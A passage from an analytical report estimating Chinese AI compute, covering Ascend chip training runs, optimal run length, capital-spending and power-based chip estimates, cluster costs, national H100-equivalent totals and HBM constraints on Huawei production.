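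That uncertainty disappears for a model with published counts. DeepSeek V4-Pro also took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so 11,000 950DTs could pretrain a model of its size in 90 days. If DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei accelerators were all 950DTs and none were serving users, they could pretrain it in about two months. This assumes DeepSeek could get its training software to work on them.

The row for peak speed reflects how Huawei sorts its chips. Lockwood lists three versions of the 950DT, with 36, 32 or 28 working matrix cores, and gives the fastest one 1.03 PFLOP/s at 8 bits. The 0.92 PFLOP/s in Huawei's cabinet specification matches a 32-core chip. If the lab received only 28-core chips, at about 0.80 PFLOP/s each, it would need 34,000 of them.

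The inputs also affect each other. A larger cluster fails more often, so tripling the number of chips makes a run less than three times as fast. Suppose servers fail as often as in Meta's less reliable cluster and each failure loses nine minutes. The cluster is then productive 86% of the time with 27,000 chips and 59% of the time with 81,000. The 30-day schedule therefore needs considerably more than three times as many chips as the 90-day one, and a lab short of chips gets more work out of each chip by running fewer of them for longer.

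### How long should the run last?

These calculations use 90 days by convention, which is close to the reported length of GPT-4's training run. A lab with too few chips may want to train for longer, but to finish by the same date it would have to start earlier, with older chips and older training methods.

Epoch AI has turned this trade-off into an estimate of the longest sensible run. Suppose a lab wants the most effective compute for its money by a fixed deadline. What a dollar buys, counting both better chips and better algorithms, grows exponentially at rate g per year. A run that starts L years before the deadline gets L years of computing, but each year of it is worth less by a factor of e^(−gL) because of the early start. The product L × e^(−gL) is largest when

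L = 1 / g.

Epoch estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware performance per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35. Then g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, and L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Actual training runs are getting closer to that limit. Among 38 frontier language models released since 2020, training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year. On that trend, the longest runs would reach the limit around May 2027, although Epoch's range is August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once labs stop lengthening runs, growth in compute has to come from more or faster chips, which is harder for a Chinese lab than for an American one.

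Labs probably don't choose the length of a run this way. In 95 runs of known length up to 2023, the GPUs were on average two and a half years behind the newest available. If labs had been trading time against better hardware, longer runs should have used less cost-effective chips than shorter runs of the same year, but in almost every year there was no such pattern. Several developers said they didn't plan around future chips because the improvements come in jumps that are hard to predict. A new generation arrives every year or two, so a lab that delays a run by three months often gets the same chip. The formula also treats the hardware as worthless after the run, although the lab can keep using it.

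The evidence supports the limit better than it supports the reasoning behind it. The longest of those 95 runs lasted six months. Labs mostly seem to weigh how much the model is still improving against the disadvantages of releasing it late, which also discourages very long runs. Eight or nine months is a sensible maximum for planning, but it isn't a prediction of what a particular lab will do.

Export controls change the limit less than one might expect, because most of g comes from algorithms. If a Chinese lab could never buy better chips but still kept up with algorithms, the best run length would be 1 / ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. If Ascend chips also doubled in speed each year at the same price, it would be 6.7 months. A shortage of chips alone therefore doesn't justify a two-year run.

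A lab with 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need 204 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which is long but feasible. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 2.8 years. In 8.6 months, the lab could reach about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a quarter of Grok 4's training compute. The lab would need about 195,000 chips to match Grok 4's training compute in that time.

The gain from each extra month shrinks quickly. If the lab lengthens a run from 90 to 270 days and keeps the same finishing date, it triples the training compute but has to settle on its methods six months earlier. At Epoch's rate of progress, methods six months older need 1.7 times as much compute for the same result, so effective compute rises only by a factor of about 1.75. Going from 270 to 360 days adds just 2%. The lab could do somewhat better by introducing new methods partway through, but changes to the architecture usually have to wait for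 the next model.

Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of the compute a lab spends on developing a model. The rest goes to smaller test models, experiments with data and post-training. A K3-scale model would therefore need at least 12 million chip-days in total, or about eight months on 50,000 950DTs. If the final run occupies the whole cluster for most of a year, the lab can't test ideas for its next model during that time unless it has other chips. Cunningham suggests using chips from other Chinese makers for experiments and keeping a large, uniform Ascend cluster free for the main run.

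## Converting capital spending and power into compute

Outsiders rarely know how many chips a company has. They more often know how much it spends, which listed companies publish every quarter, or how much power a data centre draws, which they can estimate from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. An estimator can convert either figure into a number of chips, and then into FLOP.

### From a budget to a number of chips

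Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for lasting assets such as land, buildings and machines. To get from there to chips,

chips = capital spending × share for AI × share for servers and networks ÷ price per chip,

where the price includes the chip's part of the server and the network.

The capital spending reported in company accounts can leave out large commitments to computing capacity. Tencent's capital spending was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc* (2026). The company also prepaid for computing capacity, but counted those payments under operating cash flow. Free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan with the prepayments and would have been plus 16.9 billion without them, so they came to 86 billion yuan, more than the capital spending. Capital spending can also leave out leases. By the middle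 of 2026, the five largest American cloud companies had signed about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that hadn't started yet, according to the ratings agency Moody's, as reported in 金融界's *穆迪预计美五大云厂商及CoreWeave明年资本支出超1万亿美元* (2026).

The share of capital spending that goes to AI is usually a guess, because companies seldom publish it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is a partial exception because an early plan leaked. Pandaily's *ByteDance Plans RMB 160 Billion in Capital Spending for 2026* reports that the plan set aside about 85 billion of the 160 billion yuan for AI processors.

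Cost models estimate the share of data-centre capital spending that goes to servers and networks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes $38 billion per gigawatt, with $26 billion (68%) going to servers and networks and the rest to land, buildings and utilities. The prices in ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* imply similar shares of 69% for a Chinese site with Huawei systems and 64% for an American one with Nvidia racks.

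The last input is easiest to calculate from the price of a whole system. ChinaTalk gives about $2.6 million for an Nvidia GB200 rack with 72 chips, or $36,000 per chip, and $8 million for a CloudMatrix 384, or $21,000 per chip.

Dividing a total budget by the price of a bare chip greatly overestimates the number of chips it can buy. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that xAI's Colossus 2 data centre would have 555,000 Nvidia GPUs costing about $18 billion, or $32,000 each. Epoch's estimate for the same site, which includes servers, networks and buildings, comes to $81,000 per chip.

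ByteDance's 85 billion yuan would buy 340,000 Ascend 950DTs at the September 2026 price of 250,000 yuan each, more than Epoch expects Huawei to make in the whole year. Dividing a budget by the chip price may therefore overstate how many chips a company in China can get. Pandaily's sources expected ByteDance to spend considerably more if it could buy more advanced chips.

### Buying, owning and renting

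The cost of a training run can be measured in at least three ways. The purchase cost, which is the price of the whole cluster, determines who can afford to start. The depreciation cost is the value the cluster loses during the run. The rental cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly price, which also has to cover the owner's electricity, building, idle time and profit.

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy and that the training run cost $40 million in depreciation and energy. Across the models they studied, estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high as those based on depreciation and energy. They think rental prices overstate what most leading developers pay, because those developers own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

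The simplest way to calculate depreciation is to spread the purchase price evenly over the hardware's life:

cost of the run = purchase price × days of running ÷ (365 × years of life).

If the purchase price is spread evenly over a four-year life, a 90-day run costs 6.2% of it. Cottier and colleagues instead assume that hardware loses about 28% of its remaining value each year, in line with improvements in computing performance per dollar. Under their formula, a 90-day run on new hardware costs 7.9% of the purchase price.

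The assumed lifetime of the computing equipment matters more than the choice of formula. In Epoch AI's model of a one-gigawatt American site, the full annual cost is $8.5 billion, including energy, staff, taxes and a return on the capital. It would be about $13 billion if the equipment lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. A 90-day run on the whole site would then cost between $1.7 billion and $3.2 billion.

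DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of confusion between these costs. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800-hours, including its short post-training, and priced them at an assumed rental rate of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 ≈ $5.6 million.

In early 2025 many commentators took this as the cost of developing the model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. DeepSeek had stated that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries, and it wasn't the price of the cluster.

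V3 trained on 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. ChinaTalk puts the price of a server with eight H200s, a similar chip, at $450,000. At that price the cluster would have cost $115 million, and its depreciation during the run would have been $4.5 million, assuming a four-year life. So $5.6 million is a reasonable cost for the final run, but DeepSeek needed a cluster worth about 20 times as much.

The whole programme cost even more. If the final run used a fifth of the development compute, as Cunningham suggests for current models, all the development compute would have cost $28 million at the same hourly rate, before staff costs. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, pay for researchers and engineers, including equity, made up 29–49% of the total development cost.

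### What Ascend clusters cost

Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT because Huawei hadn't published one. At that price, the 570,000 chips needed for a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $11 billion, excluding servers and buildings. If the chips were depreciated over four years, the run's share of that cost would be about $0.7 billion.

Those figures are now too low. Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that Huawei quotes more than 250,000 yuan per chip, 20–50% more than two months earlier. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) converts 250,000 yuan to $37,255. At that price, the same 570,000 chips would cost $21 billion, and depreciation for the run would be $1.3 billion. The 27,000 chips for a Kimi K3-scale run would cost about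 $1 billion, and depreciation would be $62 million.

Servers, networks and buildings add roughly 50% to the cost of the chips. At the start of 2026, an Ascend 910C card cost about $13,400 and a CloudMatrix system cost about $20,800 per chip, so the rest of the system cost about $7,400 per chip. ChinaTalk estimates that a building in China costs about $6 million per megawatt. If a 950DT needs 1.8 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the building adds $11,000 per chip. The total is about $55,000 per chip, or $32 billion for the 570,000 chips.

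Large buyers may pay less. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, to run its models rather than train them. The cards alone would cost $6 billion at the September price, but *Huawei-Aktie*, a German market report that cites Bloomberg, notes that the price varies with order size and with extras such as networking.

Bloomberg's source put the 950DT level with Nvidia's B200, which has more than four times the 950DT's 8-bit speed. The next table compares what a dollar buys, counting only the card's price. For delivered speed, it uses the earlier middle values of 15% of peak for Ascend chips and 16% for the B300 at 8 bits. The B300 price is Epoch's rough figure, and a buyer in China could not expect to pay that price.

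| Chip | Price | Peak speed (PFLOP/s) | Peak speed per dollar (billion FLOP/s) | Delivered speed per dollar (billion FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, Epoch's assumed price | $20,000 | 1.0 at 8 bits | 50 | 7.5 |
| Ascend 950DT, September 2026 | $37,300 | 1.0 at 8 bits | 27 | 4.0 |
| Ascend 910C, September 2026 | $16,400 | 0.78 at 16 bits | 48 | 7.1 |
| Nvidia B300 | $40,000 | 4.5 at 8 bits | 113 | 18 |

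The B300's lead over the 950DT in delivered speed per dollar grew from 2.4 times at the assumed price to 4.5 times at the September price. At 4-bit precision, which matters more for running models, Epoch calculated a lead of 3.4 times in peak speed per dollar, and the new price raises that to 6.3 times. Epoch also calculated that the two chips offered equal memory bandwidth per dollar, but at the new price the 950DT offers about half as much as the B300.

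The older 910C is the better buy for pretraining. It delivers nearly 80% of the 950DT's speed for 44% of the price, even though Huawei's dealers have raised its price by a fifth since January. Most of the difference in value comes from memory. Since the US tightened its export rules in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have bought much of their HBM on the grey market, where Reuters' sources say it typically costs several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

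The 950PR, which uses cheaper memory, sells for about 80,000 yuan, less than a third of the 950DT's price. Its specified ratio of memory bandwidth to 8-bit speed is about the same as an H100's, so it might be suitable for pretraining, but nobody has published a large training run on it.

### Horinger: estimating a site from outside

The estimate for Huawei's data centre at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, is a good example of one that starts from power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site 170 megawatts of IT power, 81,000 H100e and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. Huawei hasn't published any of these numbers.

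Epoch first uses satellite images to work out which buildings are running. Spinning cooling fans appear as coloured smears because the camera records different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch saw these smears on the first building in June 2025, on a second in May 2026 and on a third in August. It also saw cars parked in front of the second building. Epoch estimates that a fourth building will start in late December, which would bring the site to 216 megawatts and 104,000 H100e.

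The cooling equipment then gives the power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling has to match it. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its size and its fans. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. As a test, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

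IT power covers the chips, servers and networks but not cooling. Epoch estimates the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. Announcements of a "one-gigawatt" data centre often don't specify whether the figure is IT power or total facility power.

To get from power to chips, Epoch infers the type of chip from who owns the site and what that company could have bought a few months earlier. At Horinger these are 910Bs and 910Cs. The number follows from

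chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74),

where 1.74 covers processors, memory, networking and other equipment. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed gives 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8 bits, or 81,000 H100e.

ChinaTalk's figure of 600 kilowatts per CloudMatrix 384 provides a check on this step. At that rate, Huawei could run 283 systems on 170 megawatts, or 109,000 Ascend 910Cs. That is 86,000 H100e, within about 6% of Epoch's number. The power estimate is less certain. Epoch expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, or roughly 120 to 240 megawatts for Horinger.

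Epoch gets $6.4 billion for Horinger by multiplying its IT power by $38 million per megawatt, the rate it uses for all hardware and sites, so the figure isn't an estimate of what Huawei paid. Dividing it by 81,000 H100e gives $79,000 each, which has the same weakness. At ChinaTalk's Chinese prices, the 283 systems would cost $2.3 billion and the buildings about $1 billion, for a total of $3.3 billion, or $38,000 per H100e. Huawei probably paid even less, since it makes the chips.

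What could the site train? These Ascends train at 16 bits, where the site's peak is half of Epoch's 8-bit figure, or 8.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 30% MFU and 75% productive time, 90 days would deliver

(8.0 × 10¹⁹) × 0.30 × 0.75 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

nearly six times the estimate for Kimi K3. With an MFU of 20%, the middle value for Ascend chips, it would be 9.3 × 10²⁵. Both figures assume that every chip in all three buildings works on one run.

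Electricity is a small part of the cost of such a run. At China's average industrial price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, running at 170 megawatts for 90 days costs $22 million. Depreciating $3.3 billion over four years comes to about $200 million for the same period.

### Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis is easier to estimate because the company disclosed chip counts in a filing for a planned share sale. The filing lists 110,000 GB200s drawing 210 megawatts, then 110,000 GB300s drawing 220, then at least 220,000 more GB300s drawing over 400. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) treats these figures as server power only and adds 14% for other equipment, raising the first 210 megawatts to 239. It counts each chip as about 2.5 H100e.

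| | Huawei Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Rated compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e |
| Epoch's capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100e per megawatt | 480 | 1,180 |
| Cost per megawatt | $38 million | $38 million |
| Cost per H100e | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| FLOP in 90 days, middle values | 9.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |

Colossus 2 has 5.6 times Horinger's power but 14 times its rated compute, because Nvidia's newer chips provide about 2.5 times as much compute per watt. This efficiency difference also explains the whole gap in Epoch's cost per H100e between the two sites, since the cost per watt is fixed.

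The gap in training compute is even wider, at about 30 times, mainly because the Nvidia chips can train at 8 bits and the Ascends at Horinger can't. The figure for Colossus 2 is generous because it assumes 90% productive time, which would be hard to reach with 440,000 chips in one run, and because Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceX's AI division all use the site.

A fair rough conversion from power is 500 H100e per megawatt for 910Cs. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), on another campus in Inner Mongolia, gives 123,000 H100e for 221 megawatts, or about 560 per megawatt. The 950DT will look worse by this measure, since Epoch projects that a building full of them at Horinger will add only 37,000 H100e for 135 megawatts, or about 270 per megawatt. Part of that drop occurs because the conversion to H100e counts 8-bit speed that the 910C can't use for floating-point training.

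### Chinese and American spending

Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. In December it forecast that six American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave) would spend $800 billion in 2026, about 5.7 times as much.

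The ratio was probably higher in 2025. UBS analysts estimated that China's internet leaders spent around $57 billion that year, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent, Mint reported in January 2026. UBS and Moody's may not count the same companies, so the two ratios are only a rough guide to how quickly the gap has narrowed.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | About $25 billion | Up to $70 billion (under discussion in May) |
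| Tencent | 79 billion yuan | 134 billion yuan from April to September |
| Alibaba | 126 billion yuan (year to March 2026) | 118 billion yuan from April to September |

If Tencent and Alibaba kept up that pace for a full year, they would spend about $75 billion together. Adding $70 billion for ByteDance gives $145 billion, close to Moody's forecast. ByteDance's spending is the least reliable part of both totals. The first leak put its 2026 plan at 160 billion yuan, and The Decoder's *ByteDance plans over $30 billion for AI expansion* put it at over 200 billion yuan, or about $30 billion. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, whose headline is in Singapore dollars, later gave a figure of up to US$70 billion and warned that the company revises it at least every quarter. If ByteDance spent $30 billion, the three companies would spend about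 $105 billion in total.

A ratio of 5.7 in dollars doesn't mean a ratio of 5.7 in compute, because a dollar buys different amounts. ChinaTalk's system and building prices, with the September card price for the 950DT, give this for $1 billion:

| Hardware and location | Cost per H100e | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB200 racks in the US | $22,000 | 45,000 |
| Ascend 910C systems in China | $38,000 | 26,000 |
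| Ascend 950DT systems in China | $109,000 | 9,000 |

The American figure is lower than Epoch's $32,000 for Colossus 2, but using one set of prices for both countries makes the comparison fairer. Assuming both sides spend the same share on AI, the American companies would add about 10 times as much rated compute if all the Chinese money went on 910Cs, and almost 30 times as much if it all went on 950DTs at the September price. China's cheaper construction narrows the gap only a little. Its buildings cost $4 million less per megawatt, but its less efficient chips need more megawatts.

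Chinese companies get more compute than this from the money they spend abroad, where they can use Nvidia chips. ByteDance, for example, plans a $25 billion project in Thailand. Spending can also rise without a matching rise in compute that year. The Decoder attributes part of ByteDance's increase to rising memory prices, and money that Tencent pays in advance may not produce working chips until the following year.

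Chinese companies also can't always spend the money they have. ChinaTalk reports that Tencent cut its capital spending by a quarter in one year because it couldn't get enough chips. In May, Deng (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post that Alibaba and Tencent were counting on new domestic chips to relieve the shortage.

China looks much closer to the United States when the two are compared by power. According to the International Energy Agency, American data centres had a capacity of 52 gigawatts at the end of 2025, less than twice the 28 gigawatts in China. But those totals include many data centres with no AI chips, and a megawatt of Ascend 910Cs has less than half the rated speed of a megawatt of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

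## How much AI compute China has

No one publishes a complete count of the AI chips available to Chinese companies. Outsiders have estimated the total by adding up known sources of chips, and by working back from the computing power that China's AI services seem to need. The Chinese government also publishes a figure for chips inside the country. For early 2026, these methods give between 1.6 and about 3 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

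China's total AI compute is a poor guide to whether one lab can complete one run. A Kimi K3-scale run on 27,000 Ascend 950DTs uses about 14,000 H100e, or 0.5% of the national total of 2.8 million. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take 570,000 950DTs, or about 290,000 H100e, which is a tenth of the total. The total is a better guide to how many labs can attempt such runs while also running experiments and serving users. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compares AI compute to factory equipment. A country with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but not many.

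### Adding up the chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (Aqib Zakaria, April 2026) estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate has four parts.

| Source of chips | H100e | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Court cases, press reports, simulation |
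| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports, Epoch AI's data |
| Rented capacity abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Known data-centre projects, simulation |

Legal imports are the best-documented part of China's AI compute, because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. They include about 1.5 million H20s, which amount to only 224,000 H100e. The 116,000 imported H800s add about half as much compute. The estimate of about 198,000 A100s bought before October 2022 is the least certain, because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide and China's share is unclear.

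Chinese-designed chips total 904,000 H100e, of which Huawei's 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs account for 700,000. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, each equivalent to 0.15 H100e. Taiwan's TSMC made about 3 million dies for Huawei, which ordered them through another company to get around US rules. Heim estimates that these dies are equivalent to roughly 1 million H100e. A 910C has two dies and a 910B has one, so the Ascends in Zakaria's count contain 1.9 million dies, and TSMC alone could have supplied them all. Zakaria's count is therefore plausible, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce.

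Smuggled chips don't appear in sales figures, so their number has to be estimated. For 2024, Zakaria used an estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and counted each as one H100e. That is probably too high, because some of the chips were weaker A100s. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) accounts for this and puts the CNAS estimate at 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Zakaria ran a simulation that drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times. The median estimate rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell Nvidia chips to China.

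Epoch's own estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch starts from known allegations, which cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up almost 90% of that. Epoch discounts the allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has become public, about 25%, and gets a median of 530,000. Multiplying the number of dealers in China by the chips each one sells gives a separate estimate of 700,000.

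The 25% is the weakest input. Epoch's range is 10% to 80%, so the first result could vary by a factor of eight. Epoch also assumes that more of the chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, worth about 2.5 H100e each, which explains much of the difference between its estimate and Zakaria's. Using Epoch's smuggling figure in Zakaria's count would raise his total to about 3.05 million.

Rented capacity is the largest and least certain part of the count. Zakaria set a range for each known project, the biggest being a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and then applied a multiplier for unreported projects. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100e and describes the lower one as more likely if press reports are accurate.

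Distance is unlikely to prevent Chinese labs from using rented chips in distant data centres for large training runs, because the chips exchange data with each other inside the site and the engineers only have to send in the text and collect the results. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are a more likely obstacle. In April, ChinaTalk doubted that such training was possible because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centre, but by November its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* treated rented clusters as training capacity. It cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs.

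Zakaria appears to get the overall range by separately adding up the four lower limits and the four upper limits, which assumes that all four parts are too high or too low at the same time. If the errors were independent, the range would be about 2.2 to 4.0 million. Some errors may cancel out. For example, Epoch counts 50,000 chips as missing from Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres. If those chips are at another foreign site with Chinese customers, they belong under rented capacity instead of smuggling.

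### Working back from use

In a companion article to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs. His estimate was 2.8 million H100e, the same as Zakaria's total, which he didn't know at the time.

Most of China's demand for AI compute is for inference, or running finished models for users. Corvino estimates that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation and surveillance need as much compute as 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Business software is the largest item, at 50,000. He got that figure by estimating American demand, partly from OpenAI's disclosures, and assuming that China's is 40% as large. He also assumes that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, so China needs 237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e for inference.

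For training, he starts from the 2.788 million H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and multiplies by 1.5, because he thinks Chinese labs understate their compute. He then guesses how many runs each type of lab carries out and gets 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months of the year at 80% utilization, each chip supplies 2,336 hours, and China needs 128,000 H100e for training. Inference and training together need about 558,000 H100e.

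The last step is the largest. Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because others are in transit, newly installed, waiting between runs or held in reserve. Then

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

This seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes inference chips that are idle 45% of the time and training chips that are idle for eight months a year. On average, about 271,000 chips are working, with 237,000 on inference and about 34,000 on training (298 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year). Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million.

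The training estimate, however, looks low for late 2026. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, a K3-scale run takes about 19 million chip-hours. If the final run uses a fifth of the compute needed to develop a model, the estimated 298 million chip-hours would cover only three such models a year for the whole country.

The match between the two totals is weak evidence because the 20% comes from conversations and commonly suggested values, and Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. Those percentages give totals of 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e, which would match almost any total in Zakaria's range. The 558,000 figure is more useful because it gives a rough minimum for the chips China must have if the workload estimates are right.

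### The Chinese government's figure

China's National Data Administration puts the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million PFLOP/s at the end of 2025, or 1,590 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s). Eastmoney's *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (2026) gives the format as 16-bit. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed,

(1.59 × 10²¹) ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 million H100e.

At 8 bits, the same figure would be worth only half as much.

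The official figure is best compared with the chips in Zakaria's count that are physically in China. Those total 1.8 million H100e, or 1.4 million without the smuggled ones, and the official figure lies between the two. It supports his count better than Corvino's estimate does, because it doesn't depend on a guess about how many chips are idle.

Officials have published several later figures. People's Daily's *中国の知能演算能力は世界トップレベル* gives the industry ministry's figure for June 2025, and *我国智能算力規模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026) gives the one for June 2026. *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (高 and 向, 2026), a Xinhua report, gives the National Data Administration's figure for July. The September figure, from Pogled.info's Bulgarian report *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, is less well sourced.

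| End of | Official capacity (exaFLOP/s) | H100e, if all at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.2 million |
| July 2026 | 2,450 | 2.5 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.6 million |

The growth is hard to explain with new chips alone. The official total rose by 0.8 million H100e in the second half of 2025. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts Huawei's output for all of 2025 at 805,000 Ascends, equivalent to roughly 0.55 million H100e. Other Chinese chips and smuggled chips could account for part of the gap, but some of the increase probably came from chips bought earlier or from more complete counting. The jump between June and July 2026 also suggests that the two agencies count differently. Only 59% of the July total was on the national monitoring platform.

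More recent outside estimates are much higher than Zakaria's. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Hindustan Times reports that the institute attributes another fifth of the total to smuggling. That leaves about 2.7 million H100e of legal imports and Chinese chips, close to the official 2.6 million for September. The two figures are consistent if the government's count mostly misses smuggled chips.

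ChinaTalk's revised model from November implies a still higher total of about 6 million H100e. It estimates that rented capacity is roughly 1.2 million H100e, or a fifth of China's supply.

### How memory limits Huawei's output

Additions to China's stock of AI compute depend heavily on Huawei, whose output depends on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel, Kourabi and colleagues estimated that Chinese and Taiwanese factories could supply enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if there were enough memory to go with them. Since the US restricted HBM exports in December 2024, Huawei has relied on a stockpile, smuggling and Chinese suppliers that have only just started making HBM.

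Epoch AI estimates production by working out how much memory each source provides and dividing by what one chip needs. The stockpile is the clearest example. Chinese companies had bought about 13 million stacks of 16 GB each before the restrictions took effect, and Epoch assumes that 80% went to Huawei:

13 million × 16 GB × 0.8 ≈ 166 million GB.

By the end of 2025 Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB of HBM each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each. Epoch assumes that a fifth of chips fail during packaging, so this production used up 122 million GB. At the same failure rate, the remaining 45 million GB is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

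Epoch bases its estimate of Chinese HBM supply on the number of wafers started. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 by the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so most of the wafers started in the second half of 2026 come too late for that year's Ascends. Epoch accounts for the gradual growth and this delay, which makes its estimate of what Chinese HBM can support in 2026 a quarter of what it would be without them. Epoch assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all the HBM from XMC, a smaller supplier.

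| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, no HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, with the combined compute of 23 million H100s (23 million H100e). Huawei makes a quarter as many chips but less than 4% as much compute. Half of Huawei's chips use slower memory, so they avoid the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese HBM supports about an eighth of Huawei's total compute. Huawei also gets 340,000 H100e from 910Cs, but it can't repeat that once the stockpile runs out, which Epoch expects this year.

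The smuggling figures in this calculation are speculative. Epoch looked at two Samsung distributors suspected of sending HBM to China, treated their unusually high revenue as coming from smuggling, and converted it to memory at $15 per GB. But smuggled HBM affects the 2026 total much less than the 950PR does.

### Production to 2028 and beyond

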